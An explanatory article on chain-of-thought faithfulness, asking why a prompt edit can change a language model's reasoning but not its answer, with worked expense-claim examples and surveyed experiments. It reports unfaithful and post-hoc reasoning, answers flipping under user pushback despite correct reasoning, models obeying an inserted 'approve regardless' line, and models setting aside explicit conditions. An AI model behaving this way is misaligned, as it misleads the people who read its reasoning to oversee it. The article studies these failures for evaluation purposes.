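# When a Prompt Edit Changes a Language Model's Reasoning but Not Its Answer

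## Prompt, reasoning and answer: the terms and the possible explanations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Asking for it improves results on many problems. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before every answer, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes). People who run these models read the reasoning to see why the model gave its answer, and they edit the prompt (the text the model receives) when they want a different answer. Sometimes the reasoning changes to reflect the edit, but the answer stays the same.

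Suppose a company uses a model to approve or reject expense claims. An employee claims £48 for a taxi to a client's office. The file holds a card statement showing the payment and a calendar entry for the meeting, but no receipt. The model writes in its reasoning that the date and amount fit the meeting, and it approves the claim. The operator, meaning whoever at the company writes the prompt, thinks this is too lax and adds the line "give weight to missing receipts". On the next run, the model writes that the missing receipt counts against the claim but that the card statement confirms the payment. It approves the claim again.

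The operator can't tell from the output whether the instruction affected how the model reached its decision. The model may have weighed the missing receipt, which is all the operator asked for, and found the rest of the file stronger. Or it may have settled on approval before writing the first word, in which case the sentence about receipts played no part in the decision. Both processes could produce the same transcript, word for word.

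### Two routes from prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it processes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board before each reset. The person has to use the board to keep anything they will need after the reset. But they can do a lot of work in ten seconds without writing it down, and what they do write may be in a private shorthand.

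So the writing on the board is used to continue the work, but it isn't a record of that work. Levy and colleagues give another example, using arithmetic. One program writes the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, computing each term from the earlier ones. Another computes the same series but adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads. Its board shows 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and the program still reaches 42.

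When the expenses model writes "approve", its context contains the reasoning as well as the claim, the card statement and the operator's instruction. The model can compute its answer from any of these. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the reasoning comes before the answer, but "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

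The prompt can therefore affect the answer in two ways. It can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer (the mediated path), and it can also shape the answer without going through the reasoning (the direct path). Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) make the same distinction in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* and treat the direct path as a shortcut that makes the visible reasoning misleading.

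Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, separated the question's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. They took a question such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", made a second version about Neptune, and had GPT-4 write reasoning for each. They then paired the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning. Because the reasoning was unchanged, any change in the answer must have come directly from the question. To measure the effect through the reasoning, they paired the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning. On StrategyQA, the set of questions this one comes from, swapping the reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 40 points and swapping the question lowered it by 22. On a test of causal understanding, swapping the reasoning lowered accuracy by 29 points and swapping the question lowered it by 48.

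Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, do the same sum with probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. For the taxi fare it would be:

- Direct effect = P(approve | new prompt, old reasoning) − P(approve | old prompt, old reasoning)
- Mediated effect = P(approve | old prompt, new reasoning) − P(approve | old prompt, old reasoning)

The direct and mediated effects can have opposite signs. When Zaman and Srivastava hid a hint in a prompt's metadata, the mediated effect for the model Qwen-3-32B was negative, meaning that the reasoning it wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. An edit could in principle push the answer one way directly and the other way through the reasoning, leaving it unchanged.

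The mediated path can also be very strong. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included a certain expected element in over 99% of their responses. Planting hints in their reasoning cut that rate by 73 to 92 percentage points. So we can't explain the taxi fare's unchanged approval by saying that written reasoning never matters.

### Where the unmoved answer sits

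An edit can change the reasoning or leave it alone, and it can change the answer or leave it alone.

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning changes** | The reasoning brings up the missing receipt and the model rejects the claim | The reasoning brings up the missing receipt and the model still approves |
| **Reasoning stays the same** | The reasoning never brings up receipts and the model rejects the claim | The reasoning never brings up receipts and the model approves |

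The operator's puzzle is the top-right case, where the reasoning changes but the answer does not. A good deal of the research on misleading reasoning concerns the bottom-left case, where the answer changes but the reasoning does not. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models that reached opposite conclusions on the same question wrote highly similar steps, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B under adversarial pressure and found that, on three sets of questions, the reasoning was still correct in 50 to 55% of cases when the answer first flipped. The figure was 32% on school arithmetic, where the answer is the last line of the working.

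Those results are good evidence for a direct path but provide little evidence about the top right, which one common test can't detect. The counterfactual test edits the input and records a failure when the answer flips and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which adapts the test to questions about images, points out that an answer that doesn't flip can never count as a failure. A model that discusses receipts and approves regardless will therefore always pass.

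### Acknowledged, faithful, post-hoc

The expenses model acknowledged the instruction, which means only that its reasoning mentions the edited material. Acknowledgement also varies in degree. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sorts reasoning about clinical questions by the role a cue in the prompt played: the cue swayed the answer, the model mentioned it only at the end to check an answer already reached, the model mentioned it but gave an answer other than the one it suggested, or the model never mentioned it. In the written reasoning, a receipt mentioned as a final check can look much like one the model weighed and overruled.

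Zaman and Srivastava warn that a search for the cue's words will mistake checks at the end of the reasoning for influence. They also found that such a search can miss influence, because reasoning that never mentioned a hint still carried part of its effect to the answer. Similarly, explanations in the image study left out a removed object when its removal had shifted the answer probabilities a lot, and mentioned it when the shift was small. These mismatches are a reason to compare mention with impact, which is the size of that shift.

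Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues use the wording of Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Beyond this, definitions differ. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text reflects how the model decided, and causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the text. For Jia and colleagues, faithful reasoning should contain enough to determine the answer and capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and tampering with the reasoning should change the answer.

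Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the longest list of requirements in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They apply the last requirement less strictly because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

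Their requirement that each step matter is hard to apply to the taxi fare. The example test they give is to replace a step with its negation and count the step as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. If "there is no receipt" becomes "there is a receipt", the model will surely still approve the fare, so the test counts the remark about receipts as irrelevant. But the result would be the same if the model had considered the missing receipt and found it less important than the reasons for approval, because removing a reason against approval can't turn an approval into a rejection. In cases like this, the test has to measure probabilities or check what happens when the reasons for approval are weaker.

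Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that the model writes after its answer is effectively fixed. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call an answer pre-committed if it is fixed before the reasoning begins. Lanham and colleagues distinguish post-hoc reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. They hold that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that other reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful but still can be.

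*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, includes a diagram in which computation inside the network produces the answer and the text separately. The text then doesn't cause the answer, but it may still correctly describe how the model reached it. Similarly, an accountant who sees at a glance that a claim is fine, and afterwards writes down the two facts that made it fine, has written an honest note. Text can also affect the answer without explaining it correctly, because the answer might depend on something hidden in the text's phrasing rather than on the reasoning a reader sees.

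An answer that ignores the reasoning is not always a fault. Cox and colleagues consider a model that could answer a simple question outright but finds a mistake planted in its scratchpad. Following the mistake would count as faithful but produce a wrong answer. In nostalgebraist's version, a machine takes control of a person's voice to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then returns control just before the person has to name the main language of Paris.

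### Five explanations, and how to tell them apart

Back to the approval that didn't budge. Five explanations are in play, and more than one can hold at once.

The least interesting explanation is that the edit had no bearing on the right answer. Perhaps company policy requires receipts only above £75, so approval is correct with or without the new line. We can test this explanation with an edit that must change the correct answer. *VisualFLIP* (2026) does this with pairs of nearly identical pictures, in which one small alteration, such as a turned mirror in a diagram of a laser's path, changes the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer for both has failed to use the altered part. In the expenses example, the edit could be "reject any claim without a receipt". If the model still approves the claim, irrelevance can't be the reason. The original wording doesn't allow this test because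 "give weight to" doesn't specify how much weight, so nobody can mark the approval wrong.

Another possible explanation is that the missing receipt counted against the claim but the card statement outweighed it. If so, the missing receipt should become decisive as other evidence is removed. An experimenter can test this by removing the card statement, then the calendar entry, and running each version of the claim with and without the instruction. If the instruction makes the model reject a version it would otherwise have approved, the instruction can carry weight. Matching verdicts on every version would give no sign that it does. Because the reasoning credited the card statement, removing that document in particular should make the difference.

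An edit can also change the probability of an answer without changing the answer itself. Siegel and colleagues point out that an edit that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% looks decisive, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% seems to have no effect. The operator's line may have raised the chance of rejection from 2% to 40%, and running the claim many times would show this. *FormInv* (2026), which rewords mathematical theorems to see whether models change their answers, takes eight samples per item because a single run can't distinguish a reliable result from a borderline one. Each run has to start the reasoning afresh, because once a finished piece of reasoning has concluded "approve", the probability of that answer will usually be close to 100%. An outweighed instruction will often shift the probabilities without changing the answer too, but under the threshold account,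 the cause of the shift may be something other than the reason given in the text.

Pre-commitment is the explanation that worries people. The model's internal state already favours approval when it starts to write, so it fits its reasoning to that verdict and mentions receipts because the prompt did. Evidence for this could come from early answering, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once, or from a probe, a small classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal activations. But the model processes the instruction before it writes anything, so even an early verdict may take receipts into account. To show that the model ignored the instruction, one must find that the early probability of approval is the same with and without it. Swapping in an argument for rejection is a weaker test because, as Cox and colleagues note, whether a model forms an answer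 in advance is a separate question from whether later text can override it.

Last, the model may have misread the instruction or given it little authority. "Give weight to missing receipts" could be read as a request to comment on missing receipts, which the model did. Or the model may have discounted the line, perhaps because it sat in the same block of text as the employee's own note, where a dishonest claimant might plant instructions. Sometimes the model states such a reading in its reasoning. Where it doesn't, rewording the line ("treat a missing receipt as a reason to reject") tests for misreading, and moving the same words to the part of the prompt reserved for the operator tests for distrust. One rewording is not enough, because a single changed verdict may show only that the model is sensitive to phrasing. In *FormInv*, paraphrase alone reliably flipped a correct answer on 35% of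 theorems for Claude Haiku and on 4% for DeepSeek V3.

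## Comparing reasoning and answers before and after an edit

Researchers can study an edit by running the model with and without it and comparing the outputs. Outputs also vary when the prompt stays the same, because the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Two runs of the taxi claim will therefore produce different reasoning and occasionally different verdicts. The comparison shows that the edit had an effect only if the edited runs differ from the unedited runs by more than the unedited runs differ from each other.

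### How much outputs vary without an edit

*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that nobody can interpret a reasoning model from a single chain of thought, because each prompt can lead to many. Its method is to regenerate the reasoning many times from chosen points and compare where the continuations lead. It also counts how many times a sentence's content must be deleted before it stays out of the reasoning, since a model may write a deleted point again a few lines later. In the expenses example, a remark about receipts in one run with the edited prompt could be a response to the new instruction or something the model writes in a third of runs even without that instruction.

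The randomness also affects what "the answer would have been different" means. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives the example of software that seeds its random choices with the clock time. If we keep every detail of the sampling fixed, the most likely output for a different prompt could depend on whether we ran it on Tuesday or Wednesday. Treating the sampling as truly random avoids this, and we then compare the probability of each answer under the two prompts.

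Suppose the operator runs each version of the taxi prompt 20 times. The reasoning mentions the missing receipt in 5 of the original runs and 19 of the edited ones, so the edit clearly changed the reasoning. The model approves the claim 18 times before the edit and 16 times after. That difference could easily be chance, but 20 runs per version are too few to rule out an effect on the answer. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, a study of rule-based decisions, Chun and Elkins (2026) calculate that a sample of this size can reliably detect only shifts of about 44 percentage points or more, so a drop in the approval rate from 90% to 60% could go unnoticed.

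Some experimenters remove the randomness by always picking the most probable token. This makes the two versions easier to compare, but even a trivial edit can change one early word and, as a result, the rest of the text. An irrelevant edit of about the same length is therefore a useful control.

### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test, which looks for edits that change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions and explain their answers. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. One item describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, followed by "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained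 that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person, without mentioning the word "blue".

To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Together, these methods found a word that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation for up to 37% of items in the sentence task, up to 52% in spotting which of two sentences defies common sense, and up to 59% in common-sense multiple choice. The experimenters tried many insertions on each item and needed only one to succeed, so these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on another part of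 the input. An explanation that mentions only that part would then be incomplete, though not exactly wrong.

They also tested whether the reasons in an explanation were enough to produce the answer. For the common-sense sentences, they replaced the sensible sentence with the model's own explanation and asked again. The prediction changed for 23 to 40% of items, depending on the training setup. The expenses operator could similarly cut the file down to the facts the reasoning cites and check whether the model still approves the claim.

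### Comparing mention with impact

A model can pass the insertion test by keeping its answer or, as Siegel and colleagues point out, by copying the whole input into its explanation. To address both problems, they use a correlational counterfactual test, which makes many edits and checks whether the explanation mentions influential edits more often than other edits.

They measure an edit's impact by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q:

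TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible answers x. Halving it avoids counting each shift in probability twice, as a decrease for one answer and an increase for another. When the only answers are "approve" and "reject", the distance is the absolute change in the probability of approval.

Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the Pearson correlation between impact, I, and mention across all the edits:

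r = Σ (I − average I)(M − average M) / √[Σ (I − average I)² × Σ (M − average M)²]

A positive score means that the explanation tends to mention the edits that had more impact. The example below uses five invented edits to the expenses prompt, each made separately. Models A and B both approve the original claim 90% of the time. For simplicity, their approval rates also match after each edit, and they differ only in which edits their explanations mention.

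| Edit | P(approve) after edit | Impact | Model A mentions it | Model B mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give weight to missing receipts" | 0.60 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| "The card belongs to another employee" | 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| "The taxi was blue" | 0.90 | 0.00 | No | Yes |
| "The meeting lasted two hours" | 0.95 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| "This is the third taxi claim this week" | 0.70 | 0.20 | No | Yes |

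The average impact is 0.25, so the five impacts differ from the average by 0.05, 0.45, −0.25, −0.20 and −0.05. The squares of these differences add up to 0.31. Model A mentions two of the five edits, an average of 0.4. Its mentions differ from that average by 0.6 for the two edits it includes and −0.4 for the three it leaves out, and the squares add up to 1.2. Multiplying each impact difference by the matching mention difference and adding the results gives 0.50. Model A's score is therefore 0.50 / √(0.31 × 1.2), or about 0.82.

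Model B mentions every edit, so each mention equals the average and all its differences are zero. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, which gives no score. If B instead leaves out one edit at random, its score is −0.10, −0.90, 0.50, 0.40 or 0.10, depending on which edit it omits. These scores average to zero, so mentioning nearly every edit doesn't help B on average, because its mentions contain no information about which edits mattered.

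The insertion test can't distinguish model A from model B. Only the edit about the card changes the most likely answer, and both models mention it, so both pass. The correlational test also uses the receipts instruction, which made rejection four times as likely without making it the most likely answer.

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2 70B, with the model answering first and explaining afterwards, and the tests disagreed about which task it explained more faithfully. On the insertion test, it did better on common-sense multiple choice, where it left out the decisive word in 24% of cases, compared with 29% on the sentence task. On the correlation test, it did worse on multiple choice, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.41 on the sentence task. Its multiple-choice explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned most inserted words, whether or not those words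 had any impact.

### Long explanations and large models

In the worked example, a model that mentioned only the card would score 0.90, beating model A. It would score higher because it omitted the receipts instruction, even though that instruction moved the approval rate by 30 points. One edit has far more impact than the rest, so the correlation favours an explanation that mentions only that edit.

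Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied this preference for short explanations across 75 models. They proved that explanations unrelated to impact can get a perfect score on the insertion test but can't score above zero on the correlational test. They also found that random insertions rarely change an answer. On the task of spotting sentences that defy common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's prediction. When influential edits are this rare, mentioning edits that don't change the answer lowers a model's score far more than missing an influential one.

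Suppose 1.4% of edits change the answer. A concise model mentions 50% of those edits and 5% of the rest, while a thorough model mentions 90% and 40%. The gap between the two rates is larger for the thorough model, at 50 percentage points against 45. But if we measure impact only by whether the answer changed, the correlation between impact and mention is higher for the concise model, at about 0.23 against about 0.12.

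Siegel and colleagues also proposed counting impact as yes or no, which lets experimenters test proprietary models that don't reveal their probabilities. This simplified test accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation scores. It works poorly for the taxi claim, though, because the receipts instruction left approval as the most likely answer. The test would treat the instruction as having no impact and count model A's mention of it as a false alarm. Model A's score would fall from 0.82 to 0.61.

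To avoid penalising longer explanations, they also asked each model for explanations of different lengths and measured how well it distinguished influential edits from harmless ones across all the lengths. A score of 0.5 means it could not distinguish them, and 1 is perfect. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones within each family, and scores on all the measures rose with accuracy. But the tasks were ordinary common-sense questions, where there is little reason for an accurate model's explanation to hide how it reached its answer. The result might not hold for a model that relied on something its users would object to.

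### Asking the question backwards

Reversing a comparison always changes the correct answer, while inserting an adjective usually doesn't. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built 4,834 pairs of questions like "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They filtered out ambiguous questions and pairs where the same answer could be right both times. A model that answers No to both questions has made a mistake, and its reasoning may show how it justified each answer.

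Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered No. When it was asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the same reasoning should have led to Yes. Instead, the model wrote that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and answered No again. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. It often got the reversed question right, so a single pair of runs could have shown either consistent or contradictory answers.

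Arcuschin and colleagues drew ten responses to every question from models dating from 2024 and 2025. They called a pair of questions unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards answering Yes or No across all questions of that type. Finally, the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

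| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
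| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. When the researchers drew many more responses from eight of the models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions, so chance probably produced some of the rest. They also estimate that about 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous, which exceeds the flagged share for nine of the sixteen entries in the table. An ambiguous pair won't necessarily meet the conditions, but a few could matter when so few pairs are flagged. Before the researchers improved their filter for ambiguity, the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%.

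The higher rates are better evidence that a lean towards one answer can shape the reasoning. Another possible cause is that rewording a question leads the model to recall different facts. Models did often change their facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates. But in a typical model, 18% of the flagged pairs kept the facts consistent and changed only the argument, as in the river example. Different recall can't explain those pairs. In about half of the flagged pairs, the facts changed but the style of argument didn't, so faulty recall could be the cause.

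The operator could apply the same test to expense claims by asking "Should we approve this claim?" in some runs and "Should we reject this claim?" in others. If the model usually says Yes to both and gives reasons each time, it is responding more to the form of the question than to the receipts.

### Breaking the reasoning on purpose

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for edits that would spoil a model's reasoning without changing its correct answer. Their method, MATCHA, inserts random tokens into a question. It then replaces them with tokens chosen to change the reasoning but not the answer, using the model's gradients to estimate how each replacement would affect the output. MATCHA uses a second model to filter out replacements that change the question's meaning.

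In one example, Joan has nine blue balloons, Sally has five and Jessica has two. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, correctly answered that they have 16 in total. The edit added stray text to the question, including "amps-bal". The model still answered 16, but its reasoning treated Amps-bal as another child with two balloons and reached 18. It then rechecked the question because of the mismatch.

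In all of these experiments, the model answered before giving its reasoning, so the reasoning could not have produced the answer. Jiang and colleagues chose this order because, when a model reasons first, damage to the reasoning often damages the answer too. That is a good reason, but the order means MATCHA can't measure how often broken reasoning leaves the answer unchanged when a model reasons first. It does show that a model can give a correct answer and then fail to explain it.

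Even under these conditions, correct answers with faulty reasoning were fairly uncommon. Averaged over three sets of questions, the edits produced them in 4% of cases for Qwen 2.5-7B and in 11 to 14% for the other four models. Both the reasoning and the answer went wrong much more often, in 30 to 50% of cases. On school arithmetic, random insertions produced a correct answer with faulty reasoning 10% of the time for Llama-3-8B, and MATCHA's targeted search raised this to only about 15%.

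### When the answer changes and the reasoning doesn't

Experiments on social pressure find the opposite mismatch, where the answer changes but the conclusion reached in the reasoning does not. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, a model answered a question and then faced eight rounds of pushback with no new evidence. One question asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and Qwen3-32B correctly chose C, a location between two folds at the back of the mouth. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options in its reasoning and settled on C again, but then answered D.

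About half of Qwen3-32B's first flips came with correct reasoning when thinking mode was on, compared with only 13 to 15% when it was off. The paper concludes that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers. However, the flip counts suggest that thinking mode raised the share of flips with correct reasoning mostly by preventing the other flips. On the general-knowledge questions, the model flipped on 179 with thinking off and 67 with it on. The percentages imply that flips with correct reasoning rose from about 23 to 34, while flips whose reasoning no longer reached the correct answer fell from about 156 to 33.

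The researchers also measured the probability of each answer letter right after the reasoning. In 84% of the cases where correct reasoning came with a wrong answer, the correct letter was still the most likely at that point. The errors clustered in rounds where the user had suggested a particular wrong letter, which is consistent with the user's message directly influencing the answer. Rewriting the answers to match the reasoning made the results worse. On the general-knowledge questions, it corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and harmed 56%, because the reasoning often also discussed the user's wrong option.

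*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that pressure from a user can change their reasoning. Under the most effective kind of single-message pressure, the models gave in to the user in their reasoning at different rates: 31% of cases for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and 79% for GPT-5.4-Mini.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* compared the reasoning behind opposite answers more directly. Eight models received factual questions and a document containing a wrong answer. In one version, the document came after the model's own answer. In another, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one version and rejected it in the other.

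The study removed phrases such as "the document says" and scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, which is 96% of the 0.817 average for pairs with the same answer. Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140. GPT-4o was the one clear exception, with similarity 0.132 lower when the answer changed. Its reasoning included specific facts in one version and an admission of ignorance in the other. That result comes from 12 pairs, and some other models had as few as three.

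Reasoning may have affected the answer even when the two versions of it are very similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote twice about Tsutomu Seki, whom the document falsely described as a politician. Both times, it said that Seki is a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and teaches guitar. In one version, it added that a politician might share Seki's name, and it accepted the document's claim. In the other, it said that the claim didn't fit what it knew, and rejected it. The two texts had a similarity score of 0.916, but they differed in the sentence that justified the answer. Similarity scores would have the same problem with reasoning about the taxi claim, since most of that reasoning would list the file's contents whatever the verdict.

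### When the answer should stay the same

Chun and Elkins tested edits that should make no difference. They gave eight models decisions about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals, each with fixed rules. In one case, the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse the loan. Chun and Elkins added either an emotional account of the applicant's hardship or a neutral passage of similar length, on a subject such as a botanical garden, and ran each version 20 times. In a separate version, they raised the credit score to 700, which should change the decision.

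Across all the decisions, emotional stories changed the rate of favourable outcomes by −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral text (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Decisions differed in 2.9% of matched pairs. About 45% of those changes favoured the applicant and 55% went against the applicant, which is consistent with mostly random variation between runs.

When the evidence changed, the models responded correctly 82% of the time overall and at least 97% of the time in four of the loan and triage cases. But in two of the grade appeals, they responded correctly only 44% and 55% of the time. The steady answers in those two appeals are weaker evidence that the models can set an emotional story aside, because the models may have been unresponsive to changes in general.

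Chun and Elkins also read 360 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek R1. Every time the prompt included an emotional story, the model mentioned it, rejected it as irrelevant and then applied the rules. The story changed the reasoning but not the answer, which was correct. That doesn't prove that the model reached its decision by considering the story and setting it aside. The study's standard prompt labels the story as inadmissible and includes an instruction to list the material the model ignored, so a model that had already settled on refusal could have written the same thing to follow the prompt.

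The clear rules may also have helped. Another case depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", which is a matter of judgement. In that case, the emotional story raised favourable decisions by 8 points, although the uncertainty range included no effect. Direct orders had a much larger effect than stories. When the experimenters added a line telling the models to approve regardless, seven of the eight complied, and approvals rose by 51 points.

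## Instructions that reasoning models acknowledge and override

A hardship story shouldn't change a loan decision, so a model that mentions the story and still refuses the loan has responded correctly. But if the operator gives an explicit rule, such as "reject any claim without a receipt", and the model still approves a taxi fare with no receipt, it has made a mistake.

The model may have missed the rule, misread it (perhaps by counting the card statement as a receipt), or understood it and approved the claim anyway. If the reasoning mentions the rule, that is good evidence that the model noticed it. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can take in an instruction without writing about it.

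### Familiar problems with a changed condition

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. They began with 90 questions from AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, and 130 of the hardest questions in MATH500, a widely used test set. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each question, adding a condition meant to change both the solution and the answer. o4-mini and then a human annotator removed variants that contradicted themselves, had no solution or stayed too close to the original, which left 84 of the 1,100.

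The researchers also wrote 80 puzzles by altering ten classics so that the answer is obvious. One asks how to measure exactly three gallons when one of the jugs holds three gallons. Another is based on a puzzle about a full parking garage with infinitely many spaces, where the attendant makes room for a new car by moving all the others along. In the altered version, the garage is only partly full, so the new car can go in any empty space.

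Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the faulty reasoning. In one, which they call interpretation overload, the model finds several meanings in a plain condition and may switch between them. For example, one puzzle changes Fibonacci's rabbit problem, where a growing family of rabbits breeds every month, by making the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits should never change. A reasoning model noticed the condition but dismissed its literal meaning as trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence.

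In input distrust, the model assumes that the user has made a typing or translation error. One prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Users do make typos, and Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting one is not inherently wrong.

The remaining pattern is partial attention to instructions, where the model acts on some conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones, and neglects others.

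With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 72.8% of the original AIME questions and 29.6% of the altered versions. On MATH500, its score fell from 85.5% to 30.6%. Most models did worse on the altered problems with thinking on than with it off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five pairs. For DeepSeek, "off" means the V3 model and "on" means R1, the reasoning model trained from it.

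| Model | AIME, off | AIME, on | MATH500, off | MATH500, on | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 47.0 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 73.3 | 52.8 |

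Every prompt asked for step-by-step working, so the models wrote some reasoning even with thinking off, and the comparison is between a short chain of thought and a long one. The gap is very large for the Qwen3 models and almost absent for Gemini on the puzzles, so reasoning at length does not inevitably cause it. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, did better on the puzzles than its base model, scoring 38.4% against 30.2%.

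The maths scores need some caution, because three of the six maths problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples have faulty answers. One answer includes x = −1 as a solution to an equation that is undefined there. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/ghi, where the letters are the digits 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84. The third problem is to find a least value that doesn't exist. The researchers scored maths answers by exact match, so a model that correctly gave only x = 3 for the first problem would be marked wrong. We can't infer the error rate across all 84 problems from three bad samples, but they make the puzzle results better evidence than the maths scores.

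### Noticing without acting

Jang and colleagues wanted to distinguish models that missed a condition from models that saw it but went wrong later. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether any part of the first 15 paragraphs of each piece of reasoning resembled a step in the correct solution. If so, they counted the model as having perceived the condition.

On the puzzles, thinking mode made Qwen3-32B more likely to identify the condition but much less likely to act on it. The model passed the perception test in 96% of runs with thinking on and 84% with it off. When it passed, it reached the right answer 38% of the time with thinking on and 74% with it off. So about 59% of all runs with thinking on passed the test but ended in a wrong answer, compared with 22% with thinking off. Runs that failed the test and ended in a wrong answer made up 3% of the total with thinking on and 11% with it off.

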